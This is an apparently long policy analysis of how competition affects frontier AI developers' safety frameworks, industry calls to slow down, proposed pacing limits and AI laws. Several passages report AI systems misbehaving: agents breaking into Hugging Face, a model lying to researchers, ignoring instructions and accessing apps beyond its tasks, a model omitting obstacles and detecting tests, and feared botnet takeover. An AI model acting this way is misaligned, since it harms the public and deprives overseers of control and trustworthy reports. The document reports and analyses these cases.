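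In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

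These conditions would stop OpenAI from lowering its standards to its rival's level, but would let it come close. The condition about overall risk also gets easier to meet as the number of dangerous systems on the market grows, because each new one adds less to the total. Meta's test has a similar weakness, because once a rival sells a model with some dangerous ability, Meta's model no longer makes that danger uniquely possible.

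Fortune (2025) reports that critics singled out OpenAI's clause when it appeared, and that the new version of the Preparedness Framework made tests for disinformation voluntary. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the same version, argues that it "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out what to do about Critical capabilities. That gap became important 16 months later, when OpenAI had a model that might have such capabilities.

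### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic has changed its rules for responding to rivals the most and has explained its reasons at the greatest length. In 2023 it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated that promise. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. A footnote in the 2024 and 2025 versions made an exception, letting the company lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

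The company replaced this pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the current version in early December, attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued, the company argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry. It writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

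This is the most direct evidence of a race to the bottom in any of the frameworks. Anthropic gave up a promise because it expected rivals to be less careful, and it acknowledges that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". But the promise was about future models, so relaxing it does not show that Anthropic weakened the protections on existing ones. The same policy commits the company to maintain or improve its defences against misuse for biological weapons, and adds duties that include regular reports on the risks of its models and outside review of some of them.

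Anthropic has described its motives in different ways. When it announced the new policy, it emphasised what it had learned from more than two years of using the old one (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor reports that an executive told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

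Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy its most significant update yet. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any developer's safety promises. This is a serious problem where restraint depends on trust, because when a company withdraws a promise under pressure, its next promise is less believable.

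### A promise that depends on rivals

The new policy also includes commitments that depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
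- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These commitments do not cover a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but does not promise to. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least safety in this same situation.

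The second commitment resembles cooperation in a stag hunt, but it binds Anthropic only if Anthropic has strong evidence about *all* the relevant competitors, so one secretive company could release it from the promise. Credible outside evidence about each company's safeguards could therefore affect what Anthropic has to do, though a review of published research could not supply enough of it.

### Which changes cite competition

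The table lists the main changes that OpenAI and Anthropic have made since the start of 2025. It draws on the companies' own documents, including the changelog in Anthropic's policy.

| Date | Change | Direction | Did the company cite rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic dropped a promise to define tests for each higher safety level in advance | Looser | No. It said capabilities do not fall into neat levels |
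| April 2025 | OpenAI added its clause on rivals | Looser, if used | Yes |
| May 2025 | Anthropic no longer required its third level of security to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser | No. It said the main threats at that level did not depend on such theft |
| February 2026 | Anthropic replaced its pause pledge and added risk reports | Looser pledge, more reporting | Yes |
| April 2026 | Anthropic let its oversight trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter | No |
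| July 2026 | Anthropic narrowed its definition of automated AI research | Looser | No. It said the threshold had been hard to define |
| August 2026 | OpenAI required closer monitoring of its most capable training runs | Tighter | No. It cited its own models' behaviour |

Developers cited rivals for only two of the five changes that loosened a rule. They gave technical explanations for the other three, which may be sincere, but the timing of one gives reason for doubt. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected to that standard. That timing would also fit a company that had found the old standard too difficult to meet before the release.

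The July change could also matter for a race. Under the revised definition, AI could speed up research dramatically without crossing Anthropic's threshold if other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace steady. Anthropic argues that a steady overall pace gives no strong reason to expect a sudden acceleration. That argument is reasonable, but the new definition also delays the point at which the strictest promises apply.

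Some changes look like learning. An early version of Anthropic's policy required tests every three months, and the company finished one set three days late. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, which would look like a weaker safeguard if judged only by how often tests occur. According to Anthropic's public log, it made the change because the short deadline had forced its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

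### Testing time and missing reports

There is less evidence about what developers do in practice. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI updated its framework soon after these reports. The new version combines automated tests with more detailed reviews, according to The Decoder.

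Automation could explain part of the difference, because automated tests can finish in an afternoon what once took a team weeks. But automation cannot easily replace a tester who spends two months looking for unforeseen dangers. Outsiders would need to know what the testers did and what they had to leave out to judge whether safety suffered.

Companies have also released models without first publishing safety documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a report on the model's safety some weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the usual account of a model's safety tests, saying it was not a frontier model. A race would produce late reports, but so would more frequent releases at a company that gave paperwork a low priority.

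The most consequential lapse on record was OpenAI's failure to monitor the system that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the lapse to OpenAI having underestimated what the system could do. In August, OpenAI made new monitoring compulsory for training its most capable models. The monitoring checks every piece of text a model produces, is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed. A rival that skipped it could do roughly a fifth more of this training on the same chips.

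OpenAI accepted this cost without waiting for its competitors to do the same. This supports the idea that better knowledge of a danger can make a company more careful even in a race. However, OpenAI learned of the danger from its own accident, and the UN Panel did not publish its assessment of the attack until five weeks later.

By contrast, the Financial Times reported that same July that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The report is weak evidence until someone establishes who does that work now.

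### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, the best-known set of grades for companies' safety practices. A panel of outside experts grades each company in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Overall scores use the American grade-point scale, where 4 is an A and 1 is a D.

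Anthropic's score rose from 2.64 in the July 2025 edition to 2.67 in the December edition. OpenAI's rose from 2.10 to 2.31, Google DeepMind's from 1.76 to 2.08, Meta's from 1.06 to 1.10 and DeepSeek's from 0.37 to 1.02. In both editions, no company got more than a D for its plans to keep very capable AI under control.

These scores show no general decline during 2025, but small changes mean little because the institute revised its indicators between editions. Companies also earn credit for what they publish, so a company could raise its grade with better documents while giving its testers less time. Both editions predate Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge.

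A high rank also does not show that a developer is safe. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic, first in both editions, was not a safe AI lab. The two judgments are compatible if even the best practice in the industry is inadequate.

### When companies held a model back

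Companies have also slowed down while their rivals carried on. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the ability to exploit software flaws had made a real jump, to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

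The restriction lasted about two months, and the public version came with protections. This looks like genuine caution. The restriction also brought Anthropic publicity and gave important customers early access, so it may have hurt the company less than an ordinary delay.

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August. Its tests of a forthcoming model, Astra, could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. The company slowed work on Astra and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September.

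On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so it gave up something of commercial value by withholding it.

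But such a model is also a defective product, because few businesses would want an agent that lies to them and opens applications without permission. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it was not leaving the market to its rivals.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to the company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. The system card also records more signs that the model detected it was being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

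On 30 November, Anthropic announced the latest delay, postponing the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It may extend the delay if its safety and security work falls behind. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to that work and was moving more than 100 others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

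### What a delay costs

Investors are one source of pressure. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that in September, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. OpenAI's chief executive then said safety concerns would delay its offering, while Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5 per cent of American GDP in 2027. Much of the money is borrowed. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. These companies supply much of the computing power that developers use, and they need the revenue from it to arrive on time.

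Share prices have not always fallen when AI companies chose caution. AI shares fell in September after the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown, but Anthropic's rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after its November announcement. Investors may see a six-week delay at one company as careful management and a slower industry as lost revenue. One morning's trading is too little evidence to establish this, especially since rumours about Anthropic's research were circulating at the time.

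A second pressure comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model, which lets anyone run it and remove its safeguards. The best of these are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months. If the lead were six months, a six-week delay would use up almost a quarter of it unless the followers slowed down too. The size of the lead also limits how long a company can keep a dangerous capability from becoming widely available by withholding its own model.

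The third and newest pressure is that developers increasingly use AI to do AI research, so delaying one model can also slow the next. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of their assigned research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. These were tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate varied by type of task, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

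A withheld release is weaker evidence of restraint than it used to be, because a company that keeps a model from the public can still use it to build the next one and so keep much of its competitive benefit. Delays to training and limits on internal use sacrifice more of that benefit. Anthropic says it will try one such limit, waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make future models more capable. If Anthropic keeps to this while its rivals do not, the wait will be better evidence of restraint than an unreleased model, although two weeks is short.

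### Competition, learning or self-protection

Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom but thinks a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking Anthropic's new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in those practices afterward.

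The history of safety frameworks offers him some support. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and other companies published theirs later. But many of the later companies had promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would publish one, so imitation was not the only cause. The escape clauses spread as well. Anthropic's footnote on careless rivals appeared in October 2024, Google DeepMind's condition in February 2025, and OpenAI's clause that April.

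On the available evidence, competition has weakened what companies promise, but it is much less clear whether it has weakened what they do. Anthropic's own explanation is good evidence of weaker promises, while the evidence of weaker practices consists mostly of reports about testing time and late documents. In the second half of 2026 both companies accepted costly delays, but these followed a public accident and came when their reputations mattered a great deal to investors. Fear of lawsuits, or of selling a product that misbehaves, could produce the same caution as concern for the public.

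With better records, researchers could tell these explanations apart. If competition shortens testing, the time between finishing a model and releasing it should fall when a rival is about to launch and recover afterwards. If companies have learned to test faster, that time should stay short whatever their rivals do, and testers should find just as many serious problems before release. If companies are cautious because of liability, they should be most careful about harms for which someone could sue them and less careful about risks spread across the whole world.

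To check these predictions, an outside body would need the dates and hours of each round of tests, the problems found before and after release, and every exception managers granted to their own rules. It would also need a list of models that companies quietly delayed or abandoned. The public hears about restraint mainly when a company publicises it or a journalist finds out, and rarely hears about tests cut short to meet a launch date. Anthropic has begun to work with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could collect such records, but one company's records would not show how its rivals behave.

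## Calls from inside the industry to slow down together

In 2026 many people who work at frontier developers argued in public that the companies should slow down together. Their statements, like the pledges in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, are weak evidence of what the speakers will do. A public statement can still matter in a stag hunt, because each side learns that the others are worried too.

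### A request for the means to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

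This is a request for the ability to slow down later, so someone content with the current pace could sign it. That may help explain why so many senior people did, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, but they did not claim that doing so was impossible.

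The number of signatures cannot show how common this view is in the industry, because people chose whether to sign and there is no count of those who declined. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, gave the best reason for signing. He wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate, and that he wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for this before the government got involved.

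### Four companies in nine hours

In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. On 12 September the heads of four leading American developers endorsed a slower pace. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay at 10 a.m. Washington time. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12.30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details still needed work.

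In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show researchers much about how advanced AI goes wrong. But he argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could now greatly reduce the risk.

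His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
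3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. For the third, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses (such as making biological weapons), shared testing before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a general slowdown or pause. He defended the speed limit by comparing it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent.

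Altman said OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators. He wanted progress to be "slower than it otherwise could be", and accepted that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) have significant costs. He welcomed federal safety standards but did not think companies had to wait for them.

The four leaders agreed much more clearly on whether to slow down than on how much. They were all responding to the same essay within a few hours, so their statements are not four independent assessments of the danger.

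### Who gains from a slower race

Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei presents this as an advantage of his plan, writing that developers could do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would set limits for everyone.

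Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests another motive for these calls, as spending billions on a race for the biggest model may no longer be the best sales pitch. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show they wanted regulation that served their own interests.

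A company can support a good rule for selfish reasons, so these objections do not show that the danger is small, but they are a reason to give outsiders a say in what the rule requires. The delays at both companies that autumn weakened Sacks's objection, though neither had promised to keep slowing down if its rivals did not.

### Competition law and the White House

American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back output, and a joint promise to delay new models might count as one. Amodei acknowledged that, for this reason, some kinds of coordination would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Gomez also opposed letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules under a waiver.

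To reduce the problem, each company can publish its own data and adopt its own limit, although regulators might still object if the companies appeared to be coordinating through public announcements. Alternatively, the government can set the limit, so the companies do not have to agree on anything.

The second route depends on President Trump, who has favoured light regulation and wants to stay ahead of China. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive, later writing that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. According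 to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

The accord gave the companies an officially approved place to discuss common standards, but it did not commit any government to a slowdown.

### The limit set by China's position

Berkowitz notes that no Chinese developer made a similar call that weekend. Amodei conceded that this limits his plan. He wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them.

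This limit is tight. If American developers were six months ahead and cut their speed by half while Chinese developers continued at full speed, the lead would disappear after a year. It would last longer if Chinese developers made part of their progress by copying American models, because the slowdown would leave them less to copy.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls Amodei's account of the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, given how much also depends on factories, energy, alliances and logistics. If a brief Chinese lead would do little harm, the United States can slow down more than Amodei allows. A scientific baseline could help answer part of this question by showing how quickly a lead in models turns into practical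 abilities, though the UN Panel cannot study the military part.

### What outside evaluators could report

Pledges to slow down are more useful if someone can check them. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warned that companies would keep control of outside auditing until the commitments were firm and public. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the international cooperation needed for a slowdown was "highly unrealistic" at present, and suggested making companies more liable for harm or limiting their access to electricity and water.

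METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, soon illustrated her point when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

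METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and had the right to reveal that there were redactions.

Access made the public account more accurate. In August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version included a central estimate just below two, with a higher true figure considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. But a rival company or government cannot see most of the evidence it would need to check METR's reasoning.

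### Four ways to set a limit

In November the calls became more specific. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's measurements of how well its models predict text and proposed the measure as a basis for common limits. He acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them.

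Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. According to InfoQ's Chinese news report *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), the speed limit would bar a developer from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic's own 14-day trial is much shorter, but Amodei thinks it is enough to prevent a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. OpenAI proposed two safety principles for the industry within hours of the essay.

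In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting how companies use their computing power. Companies would regularly disclose how they use it, and an independent auditor would check the figures. A cap on research into new capabilities would shift computing power to serving customers and safety research. In their example, a company starts with 64 per cent of its computing power on capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway self-improvement by AI) by a year. They don't expect that to be enough, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

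| Proposal | Trigger | Duration | Main condition | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | The current speed of progress | A year or two would help | The slowdown must not exceed the lead over China | Embedded evaluators |
| Amodei, November | A significantly more capable model | 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend | New legislation | Evaluators, tests and audits |
| Pachocki | An agreed score for predicting text | Until monitoring of AI reaches an agreed milestone | Developers adopt common limits | Shared standards for transparency |
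| Larsen and Dean | A start date of January 2027 | About a year of delay | A cap on computing power for capabilities research | Independent audits of computing use |

Pachocki's plan would end the wait once a requirement is met, such as having a replacement for the tools that monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. Amodei's November plan sets a time limit, which is easier to enforce but could run out before researchers understand the model. Larsen and Dean propose a year of delay. If the American lead is only months, that delay would be longer than the lead and would break Amodei's condition unless China slows down too.

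### What OpenAI measured

Developers first train a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. This stage is called pretraining. To measure the result, they test the model on text it has not seen and calculate its loss:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other. A lower loss means better prediction. At a loss of 0.90, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the right tokens is about 41 per cent, and at 0.70 it is about 50 per cent.

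OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, measured on text from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Part of the acceleration could be an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI admits its test text is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord has questioned the shape of the curve.

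Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones. A developer would take about 11 months to cross that range at the earlier rate but less than seven weeks at the recent rate, which leaves little time to negotiate a second limit after reaching the first.

Developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same chips. Loss captures those gains in pretraining, which gives it an advantage over a simple cap on the computing power used to train a model. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, called loss a natural measure for limits in many possible schemes.

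### Why Anthropic thinks loss is not enough

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He and Pachocki had both signed the July statement.

His main objection is that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. The Chinese commentary *Anthropic和OpenAI吵AI限速的事，本质上是在争啥呢？* (慢速开箱, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The last column is Anthropic's own combined index of capability.

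| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below both o1 and o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz adds that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a limit on loss alone would have missed most of the progress in that period.

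A limit could also push developers in a more dangerous direction. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises two of Anthropic's concerns, that companies held back in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Reinforcement learning can teach models to exploit mistakes in how developers assign rewards, and Anthropic's research suggests that this behaviour can spread to other situations.

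These are good reasons not to rely on loss alone, but Pachocki had not proposed that. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as wanting limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan wrote that a complete scheme would need to make up for the drawbacks of loss. A limit that applied when either the loss or a capability index crossed an agreed level would have covered o3 as well as GPT-4.5, though the companies would still have to choose both levels.

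### Why the two curves do not yet make a baseline

Anthropic published its loss curve 12 days after OpenAI did, which is some evidence that openness at one company can encourage it at another. But *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights.

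Companies divide text into tokens differently, so their models' losses per token are not directly comparable. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, the one that divides it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token, while the one that divides it into 1,300 has a loss of 0.77. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a common limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. The companies could fix this by measuring loss per character on the same test text, which they would have to keep out of their training data.

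Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reports that by 8 December the two companies were sharing data but still disagreed about how to measure progress and when to slow down. This is a small test of whether shared evidence leads to a shared limit. Conditions are unusually easy because both companies are American and their leaders say they want to slow down. Two weeks is too short to call the test a failure. But the companies can accept each other's figures and still disagree, because the figures do not determine how much risk is acceptable or what researchers must achieve before development continues.

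A better, common scale would also rank the companies, which in the mathematical models can make a close race more dangerous. While the heights of the curves cannot be compared, they show how fast each company is improving but not exactly who is ahead. To reveal less, evaluators inside both companies could run the same test and publish only whether each model had crossed the limit. Rivals would then learn much less about each other's position, but they would have to trust evaluators whose evidence they could not see.

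## Laws and agreements that set a common floor

A law can impose the limit that OpenAI and Anthropic have not agreed on, but only where the lawmaker has jurisdiction. A government that fears losing developers to places with looser rules may hesitate to pass such a law or relax one it already has. Researchers have studied environmental and labour rules for decades and have found less of this undercutting than theory predicts.

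### Whether governments undercut one another

David Konisky's *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007) examined how American states enforced federal pollution rules between 1985 and 2000. States responded to enforcement in the states they competed with for investment, but they followed stricter competitors as well as laxer ones. In a race to the bottom, they would follow only the laxer ones. Neal Woods's *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation* (2006) found that one-sided pattern in surface mining, where states adjusted their enforcement mainly when it was stricter than their competitors'.

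The evidence on labour rules is less comforting. *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati, 2013) found in data on 135 countries that a country's standards tended to fall when standards fell elsewhere. The effect was stronger for enforcement than for the laws themselves. Governments kept the rules on paper but stopped applying them, which is harder for outsiders to see.

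Environmental rules held up partly because complying with them was a small part of most manufacturers' total costs, so few firms would move to avoid it. Some AI safeguards cost much more. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for its most capable training runs, and a developer delayed by several months could lose its lead. The environmental studies may therefore be too optimistic a guide to AI.

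### The California effect

Strict rules can also spread. The political scientist David Vogel (1995), in *Trading Up*, called this the California effect, after the state's limits on car exhaust. Federal law let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country, and from 1977 it let other states adopt them. The Californian market was too big for carmakers to give up. Once they had designed cleaner cars for it, they had less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere. In 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to roughly California's level.

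The effect depends on the strict market being large and on one product for everyone being cheaper to make than two. The rule also has to apply to the product itself, because a government can turn away a polluting car at the border but has little power over how a foreign factory treats its workers. Importing countries still have some influence over working conditions. *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) found that developing countries had stronger labour laws if they exported to countries with strong labour laws. Again, the effect on actual practice was weaker.

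AI only partly meets these conditions. Training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive, so a European rule about training could affect the model that everyone uses. But a developer can cheaply add a filter in one country or delay a release there. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU while releasing them elsewhere. Rules about products also give a government little control over a model that a foreign company uses only for its own research.

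Chatham House observed in March 2026 that the EU's AI law had yet to produce a "Brussels Effect", the EU's version of the California effect. Many governments that might have copied the EU had given up on binding rules or turned to the United States or China, and the EU itself was softening its approach. Governments were more drawn to investment than to comprehensive regulation.

### What binds developers now

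The table compares the duties that the EU's AI Act and the laws of two American states place on developers of the most capable models.

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main test for coverage | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | More than 10²⁶ operations, and annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million, for developers of frontier models |
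| Disclosure | Risk documents go to the regulator | A public safety framework, and a public report with each new model | A public safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days by severity, under the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | External evaluators in most cases, under the code of practice | None required | None required |
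| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York has opened registration for the companies the act covers.

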